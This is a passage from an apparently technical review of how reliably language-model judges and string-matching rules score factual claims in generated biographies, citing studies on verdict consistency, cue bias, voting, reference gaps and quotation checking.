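| Qwen3-32B | detailed | 73.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | short | 19.8% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | detailed | 44.6% | 100% |

Claude with the detailed prompt never changed its verdict on a claim, but it was wrong more often than right. GPT-5 was right far more often but changed its verdict on over a quarter of the claims. The effect of the prompt is harder to interpret because the detailed prompt added guidance as well as changing the wording. Every claim was also false, so a prompt that made a judge more likely to reject any claim would have raised its score too.

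Yagubyan tested two small OpenAI judges on ten questions, using two prompts intended to be equivalent. The majority verdict over 20 runs differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 cases (25%). The sample is small, and the rate is probably lower for clear factual claims, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers of similar quality.

The order of the evidence can also affect a judge's verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues showed their 9B judge the same passages in five different orders, it gave the same verdict all five times on only 200 of 300 claims. They did not also repeat a single order five times, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Smaller judges in *Judging the Judges* had also changed their verdicts when only the order of the reference answers changed.

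### A new version or a different judge

When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on one benchmark, about 5 of the 45 pairs of ranked models switched order. Testers should therefore record the judge's exact version, although that version may later become unavailable. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable during the study. Testers who keep a set of human-labelled claims can measure a replacement judge's error rates before comparing new scores with old ones.

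Two judges with about the same accuracy can fail different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to check claims against documents. The judges' average balanced accuracy was 76.2% and 77.4%, respectively. Yet on 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them labeled unsupported.

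### Cues that should not matter

Irrelevant details can also change a judge's verdict. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, then added cues intended to leave the content unchanged. The table shows the average change in score for one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, whose average without cues was 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
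| --- | --- | --- |
| What other reviewers thought | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| The author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Authority, such as academic citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| How carefully the answer was revised | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Which model wrote it | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Unfavourable cues had more effect than favourable ones, and even a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the score this judge gave. GPT-4.1 was less susceptible. Unfavourable cues lowered the scores it gave by an average of 0.36 points, compared with 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. However, some of the cues may be partly relevant. A language model inserted the citations, and if it invented them, a judge would have reason to object.

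Tone and length probably affect biography judges less, because splitting a text into short claims removes most of both. But a cue such as "according to Harvard historians" could remain in a claim. If one subject model often includes such cues, its score could be consistently too high or too low, and repeated runs would not reveal the problem.

### Random errors and constant errors

Random changes in verdicts do more damage to the score of one biography than to an average. If the judge decides each claim independently and accepts it with probability q, then

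standard deviation of the score = √(sum of q(1 − q) over all claims) ÷ number of claims

Suppose a biography has 30 claims. The judge always gives the same verdict on 25 of them, and its verdicts on the other five are as random as coin tosses. Each of those five adds 0.5 × 0.5 to the variance of the number of claims judged correct, so the standard deviation of the share judged correct is √1.25 ÷ 30, or about 3.7 percentage points. For the average over 100 such biographies, it is ten times smaller, about 0.4 points.

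If a lenient judge always accepts one unsupported claim per biography, each score is 3.3 points too high, and so is the average over 100 biographies or 10,000. Inconsistency and leniency cause errors of about the same size in a single biography's score, but in the average, the error from leniency is about nine times as large.

Averaging removes the randomness but not the bias that random verdicts can introduce. If all five uncertain claims are unsupported, the judge will accept half of them on average and inflate the score by 8.3 points. The errors may also be correlated. If a change on the server reversed all five verdicts at once, the standard deviation for one biography would be 8.3 points instead of 3.7.

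Averaging stabilized some of Ayyagari's rankings but not others. Gemini had a 5% flip rate, but its top one, three and five models were the same in all ten runs. For the less consistent Sonnet judges, the same judge's top three or top five differed between runs in about half of the pairs.

### What voting can fix

An editor who needs the right verdict on each claim gets no help from averaging over biographies, but can ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

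0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or 89.6%. With five judges it rises to 94.2%.

Shared errors reduce this gain. Suppose that each of the three judges is right on 80% of the claims overall, but 10% of the claims mislead all three. Each judge is then right on 89% of the remaining claims, and the vote is right on about 87% of all claims. Adding more judges can't raise that above 90%.

Running the same judge several times shows which verdict it usually gives, but that verdict may be wrong. If the judge is right on a particular claim in 40% of runs, a majority of three will be right 35% of the time. When Pavlíček and colleagues took the majority of their five reordered runs, they corrected 17 verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong. In an earlier experiment with retrieved web pages, a vote over eight verdicts got 48 of 100 claims right, while a single verdict got 50.

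Most claims don't need many votes. Yagubyan found an average flip rate of 13.6% over 50 runs at a temperature of 1. If every question had that rate, three votes would match the judge's usual verdict about 95% of the time. In practice, reaching 95% took 11 votes, because the verdicts were almost perfectly stable on many questions and close to a coin-flip on a few. A tester could run each claim three times and rerun only those with a split vote. This would miss some uncertain claims, since a judge equally likely to give either verdict will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time.

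Whether different judges make independent errors depends on the kind of error. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the rules for four safety judges without changing what the rules meant. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on less than a fifth of the items where at least one did. A panel of different judges should therefore reduce errors caused by wording.

Judges agree much more on which claims are hard to judge. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* gave ten judges the same evidence for 215 claims that human annotators had labelled supported or refuted. For 26 of these claims, at least seven judges gave "not enough information" as their final answer. If the judges had given that answer independently, at the same overall rate, we would expect fewer than one such claim. The evidence may have been insufficient for some of the 26, but a majority vote would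 not correct any errors among them.

### People disagree too

Defenders of model judges can reply that human checkers are also inconsistent. Min and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 4% to 12% of the claims, and Yagubyan cites earlier research in which people evaluating generated text disagreed about 20% of the time. A judge that changes 7% of its verdicts between runs does not look bad by comparison.

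But the human figures come from comparing two people, while the 7% comes from comparing a judge with itself. The human figures are closer to agreement between two judges, and Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of the questions. To find a human equivalent of the 7%, researchers would have to ask the same person to label the same claims twice. Human disagreement also tends to show that a claim is loosely worded. A judge's verdict may change for the same reason, or only because of a rounding difference.

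Higher agreement among judges doesn't necessarily mean better judging. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers, using the same questions, grading rules and official answers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a group of three leading models. The whole gap came from one question, where the rules did not specify how to grade a correct conclusion that omitted the decisive law. One examiner graded such answers much more strictly than the other two, and none of the 26 models applied the rules that strictly.

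A similar design would suit biographies. People and judges would label the same claims on several days, with identical evidence and instructions. Researchers would mark in advance any claims that the instructions don't clearly cover. If a judge gave different verdicts on claims that people label consistently, the problem would probably be the judge. If both people and the judge changed their labels on the same claims, clearer instructions would be the first thing to try.

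## String matching compared with a language-model judge

Unlike a language-model judge, string matching always gives the same result for the same text. It also takes very little computation, and anyone can inspect the rule it applies. But it repeats its mistakes every time, and it can reject correct statements that use unexpected words or accept false statements that contain the expected ones.

### Three matching rules

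All three rules compare a response with a reference answer, usually after a program has put both in lower case and removed punctuation.

- Exact match requires the whole response to equal the reference.
- Substring match, or containment, requires the reference to occur somewhere in the response as one unbroken string of characters.
- Word overlap looks for shared words. The strict version requires every word of the reference to occur in the response, in any order. The graded version, token F1, is an F1 score for words: P is the share of the response's words that are in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the response.

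Suppose the reference for Mira Kovalenko's date of birth is "3 March 1921":

| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Substring | All words present | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March 1921 | yes | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| She was born on 3 March 1921 | yes | fail | pass | pass | 0.60 |
| 1921-03-03 | yes | fail | fail | fail | 0.00 |
| 13 March 1921 | no | fail | pass | fail | 0.67 |
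| She was born on 1 May 1921 and married on 3 March 1945 | no | fail | fail | pass | 0.38 |

The substring rule accepts the wrong date "13 March 1921" because it contains the reference, "3 March 1921". Token F1 gives the wrong date a higher score than the correct full sentence, because the sentence has more words that aren't in the reference.

A program can solve most of these problems by first converting every date to the same format. The false claim that Kovalenko was the sole winner of a state prize in 1964 is harder to catch. A rule that searches for "state prize" and "1964" would accept this claim, and also "She never won a state prize and retired in 1964". Converting formats does not help here because the error is in the meaning of the other words.

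### The same answers under a judge and two rules

For *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, a test of knowledge about India published in August 2026, researchers scored the same responses with a language-model judge and with two fixed rules, substring match and the strict version of word overlap. Six models answered 3,471 English questions in at most five words each, and the reference answers were equally short. The judge, Gemma 3 12B, read the question, the reference and the response, and was prompted to accept any response with the same meaning as the reference.

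| Subject model | Judge | Substring | All words present | Substring score as a share of the judge's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | 62.0% | 62.2% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2% | 37.3% | 37.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 60.1% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 63% |
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7% | 27.7% | 27.9% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.1% | 21.9% | 21.4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 51% |

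String matching and the language-model judge rank the models in almost the same order. Only Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Mini swap places, and they are within about two points of each other on every measure. The scores differ by 17 to 25 points between the two methods, and the researchers conclude that string matching underestimates the models' factual knowledge.

That is probably true, but the gap doesn't prove it. The judge accepted 867 more of Gemini's answers than the substring rule did. If all of these are correct, the rule is too strict and Gemini's real score is about 87%. If they are all wrong, the judge is too lenient and the real score is about 62%. Their agreement on ranking doesn't show which is right, because a strict rule and a lenient judge can both put models in the right order.

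A few hundred human labels would settle the question. Suppose people checked 200 random answers that the judge accepted and the rule rejected, and found 90% of them correct. Gemini's score would be about 84.5%, give or take a point, provided the two methods are right whenever they agree. Checking a smaller sample of the answers on which they agree would test that assumption. The researchers acknowledge that they still need a study of this kind.

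The published scores weakly suggest that the judge is lenient. If the judge were perfect and the string-matching rule missed a fixed share of correct answers, the last column of the table would be the same for every model. Instead, it falls from 71% for the strongest model to 51% for the weakest. A lenient judge would produce this pattern because weaker models produce more wrong answers for it to accept.

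The pattern is clearest on questions about law, where the answers are often dates and spelling is less of a problem. Compared with the judge, the substring rule accepted 95% as many of Gemini's legal answers, but only 54% as many of Llama's. The judge ranked Llama above Gemma 2 in law, while both string-matching rules ranked it lower. Leniency is only one possible explanation. One reference answer is "17-10-2000", and weaker models may more often write such dates in another format. Gemini 2.5 Flash also generated the questions and picked the reference answers from textbooks, so its own answers may be more likely to use the same wording.

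In the trivia test of *Judging the Judges*, human labels showed that the "contains" rule was too strict. This makes it more likely that much of the gap in the Indian test also comes from the rule, but the two tests used different questions, models and judges.

### Gaps in the reference answers

A judge that compares a response with a reference can recognise a correct answer in different wording, but not one that the reference omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured both problems. In a first experiment, people judged 141 short answers from two models and found 115 correct. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. The models' combined score was 82% according to people, 48% by exact match and 70% by containment.

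Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, but errors in the references also caused rejections. Feng and colleagues audited the reference lists for 52 questions and judged 38 acceptable and 11 partly wrong. They could not settle the other three.

A second experiment used 998 answers from EVOUNA, an existing collection whose labels depend on agreement with the references. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them. After weighting for how the 400 were chosen, Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA are correct, and that only about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong.

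The table shows how much credit each method gave to wrong answers and how much it withheld from correct ones. For a method that only accepts or rejects, these are the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

| Method | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Token F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% |
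| Judge with references, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Judge with references, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact match did much worse here than in the first experiment, probably because many of the answers were full sentences. But even the judges withheld 16 to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved. For example, the references gave Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so the yes-or-no judge rejected the correct answer, Columbus.

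FactForm, Feng and colleagues' method, first checks whether the answer matches a reference. If it doesn't, the judge reads a short note that a model wrote by searching Wikipedia with only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. The judge records its findings on a fixed form, and a program converts the form into a score. About half of FactForm's advantage over the yes-or-no judge comes from the note, since that judge also improved when given one.

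The note can also introduce errors. A gale is force 8 on the Beaufort scale, but one note listed gales as forces 8 and 9, so FactForm accepted the answer "9". FactForm also costs about four times as much as a judge that reads only the references. The yes-or-no judge was more accurate than FactForm on the answers that EVOUNA marks correct, so the extra search may not be worthwhile if the references are complete and current.

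Errors in the labels can also lead to bad decisions about when a model should answer. Feng and colleagues used the exact-match labels to choose how to adjust each model's stated confidence. They compared the options by Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The chosen adjustments seemed to improve this score by 0.239, but measured against human labels they made it worse by 0.103. If the models had answered only when at least 80% confident, the adjustments would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the harm was much smaller (0.017) and could have been due to chance. A biography system that removes its least certain claims faces the same risk.

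For short answers, these results suggest accepting exact matches automatically and sending everything else to a judge. In the first experiment, exact matching would have settled 67 of the 141 answers without an error. It is less safe for a whole biography, because a matching date or name may belong to a different fact.

### Lists of prizes and posts

Biographies often contain lists, such as the prizes someone won. Exact match is nearly useless for these, because a list can be right in a different order or have nine correct items and one invented one. In a test of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) makes good use of word overlap to pair items in the response with items in the reference. A judge then decides whether each pair matches.

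The program calculates the overlap between every item in the response and every item in the reference, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap. The judge evaluates one pair at a time. Unpaired response items count as wrong, and unpaired reference items count as missing. With ten items on each side, this takes 10 verdicts instead of 100. It also avoids having the judge evaluate the whole list at once, since the judge tends to accept a list if most of its items look plausible.

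Overlap would be a poor way to make the final decision. If a response has "NE Patriots" and the reference has "New England Patriots", token F1 is only 0.40. In one reference item in the test, *John Wick: Chapter 4* was nominated for an award from the Las Vegas Film Critics Society. A response that changed only "nominated" to "won" would score 0.92. But to pair items, overlap only needs to be higher for the right partner than for the others. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that it aligned 99.7% of items correctly.

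People also graded 3,313 list items from 571 responses. The F1 scores based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.965 with those based on human grades and were slightly lower on average. Replacing the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with a 4-billion-parameter model changed a response's score by about 2 points on average. Comparing two short items seems easy for a judge once a program has found the right pair.

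The method still depends on a complete reference. Each list comes from a single Wikipedia table, so a real prize that the table omits would count as made up. Auditors found errors in 1.7% of 481 questions, but they checked the answers against the same tables, so they could not have noticed what the tables left out.

### A lookup in an incomplete record

If a database contains the relevant facts, a program can look them up without a judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) compared lookup with judges on technical standards for the internet, which newer standards sometimes replace. Each of 48 test answers cited a standard that was no longer in force. The judges read the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards, without any sentence mentioning the replacement. In most versions of the test, they also received a line from a record of replacements.

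With a complete record, a simple lookup found all 48 errors, and the four judges found 47 or 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. With this record, the lookup found 24 errors, and the judges found between 23 and 33. The next table covers only the 24 errors that were missing from the record.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and damaged record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
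| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the damaged record, every judge did worse than with no record and usually passed the answer without comment. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference. The judges treated a gap in the record as evidence that nothing had happened.

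The warning helped three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers citing standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. From the texts alone, the judges wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of these answers each. With the damaged record, which was right about these standards, three judges flagged none and Claude flagged 4. With the warning added, Gemma flagged one and the other three flagged 6 to 8 each.

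A biographical database has the same kind of gap when nobody has entered a person's second prize or the end of a term in office. One option is to have a program check the entries that exist and give the judge only the texts for everything else. In this test, the 24 errors the lookup found and those the judges found from the texts alone would total 37 to 47 of the 48 errors. The combination would also raise false alarms on 6 to 9 of the 48 correct answers. Shah and colleagues did not test it, and they used only one kind of document, so a tester would need to try it on biographical records first.

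### Which biographical facts suit a rule

String matching suits a fact that has only a few correct spellings or wordings, all listed in a reliable source. The scores from the Indian test fit this reasonably well. Averaged over the six models, the gap between the judge and the substring rule was 7 points in law and 9 in sports, where many answers are dates or fixed English names such as "Durand Cup". In the other seven subjects it was 24 to 30 points. The researchers attribute the large gaps to Indian words with several spellings, such as "Waghnakh" and "Vagh Nakh". This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was larger in commercial studies than in art.

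| Fact | A rule that could work | What the rule would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of birth | Convert both dates to a year, month and day, then compare them | Dates from different calendars |
| Place of birth | Compare the place with a list of its current and former names | A village in one source and the nearest city in another |
| Prize | Look up the person and year in the prize-giver's own list | Whether the text describes a win, a shared win or a nomination |
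| Occupation | Compare the job title with a list of synonyms | A description of the work that never names the job |
| Influence, motives or reputation | None | Everything that matters |

A string-matching rule needs a list of accepted spellings for names transliterated from another script, and even then a name may not identify one person. The rule must also accept a date less precise than the database's, but not one that is more precise.

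Before a program can compare dates of birth, it has to find the right date in a biography that may also give the dates of a marriage, a degree and a death. A language model can extract the date of birth, but it may pick the wrong date, and its choice may vary between runs, so the procedure is no longer fully repeatable. A tester can save the extracted values and check a sample of them, which at least separates extraction errors from matching errors.

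### Checking whether known facts appear in a biography

A tester can also start with the facts and look for them in the text. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a biography task. A program generates a network of facts about a person, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kovalenko, taught at, Kharkiv University). Fixed rules turn each fact into a sentence. The model being tested receives the facts and must write a biography of a given length that includes them all. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks whether the biography includes the content of each sentence, and the score is the share of facts it finds.

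The program already has every fact, so nobody has to search for evidence or split the biography into claims. A judge is still useful because the biography may word a fact in many ways. For example, a substring rule for "taught at Kharkiv University" would miss "joined the faculty in Kharkiv".

Checking facts in biographies seems to be one of the easier tasks for a language-model judge. Six models judged the same biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, and their average scores were all between 57.9% and 60.7%. When the same six scored news articles, for which they also had to apply a newspaper's style rules, the averages ranged from 10.4% to 28.9%. Large differences in strictness would have shown up in the biography averages, though similar averages don't prove that the judges accepted the same facts.

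Average scores for the 25 model versions ranged from 47.2% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to 89.3% for o3-mini. These scores measure how well a model includes facts it has been given, not what it knows. To measure what a model knows, a tester could use the same checklist for a real person and withhold the facts from the model. That test would measure recall of the facts in a chosen database, so it would not detect invented facts.

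### Confirming a quotation before judging it

When a system quotes its sources, a rule is well suited to checking that each quotation exists, and a judge to deciding whether it supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the two in this way for medical answers. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and had to attach a short word-for-word quotation to every claim.

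The rule accepts a quotation that matches the source character for character, or that matches once the program ignores capitals, spacing and similar formatting. It also accepts a quotation that replaces words in the middle with an ellipsis, if the remaining fragments occur in the source in the same order. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then reads the question, the claim and the verified quotations, but not the rest of the source. It decides whether the quotations fully support, partly support, do not support or contradict the claim.

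| Subject model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support after a search for more evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The two Claude models failed in different ways, which a single score would have hidden. Haiku often failed the rule because it left claims without a quotation or copied the source inaccurately. Opus nearly always quoted accurately but chose quotations that supported only part of the claim. In one case, it wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation supported only the aspirin, not the 12 weeks.

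Opus also wrote longer claims, which are harder to support in full. This explains only part of its low score, because even among claims of under 25 words, quotations fully supported 59% of Opus's claims, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's. Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had read. The last column adds the claims for which DeepSeek V4 Flash found the rest of the evidence in those sections. This column is less certain than the others, because DeepSeek both found the evidence and decided that it was enough.

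Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.85 between the two researchers, and 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each researcher. On this small sample, the judge agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement was much higher than GPT-4o's in the TREC comparison, although the tasks differ and the two researchers had helped design the test.

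The rule for omitted words can accept misleading quotations, which matters for biographies. The evidence about Kovalenko says that she "taught at Kharkiv University from 1950 and shared a state prize in 1964". A system could quote this as "taught at Kharkiv University … a state prize in 1964", and the rule would accept it because both fragments are in the source in the right order. The judge doesn't see the full sentence, so it could not detect that "shared" was omitted. Such quotations were rare in the medical test, at most 7% for any model, and a tester can avoid the problem by showing the judge the complete sentence.

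Zhang and colleagues stress that a claim can be easy to verify and still be medically wrong, for example because the guideline supporting it is out of date. Similarly, a biography that quoted Wikipedia's mistaken sentence about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards would pass both string matching and the language-model judge.
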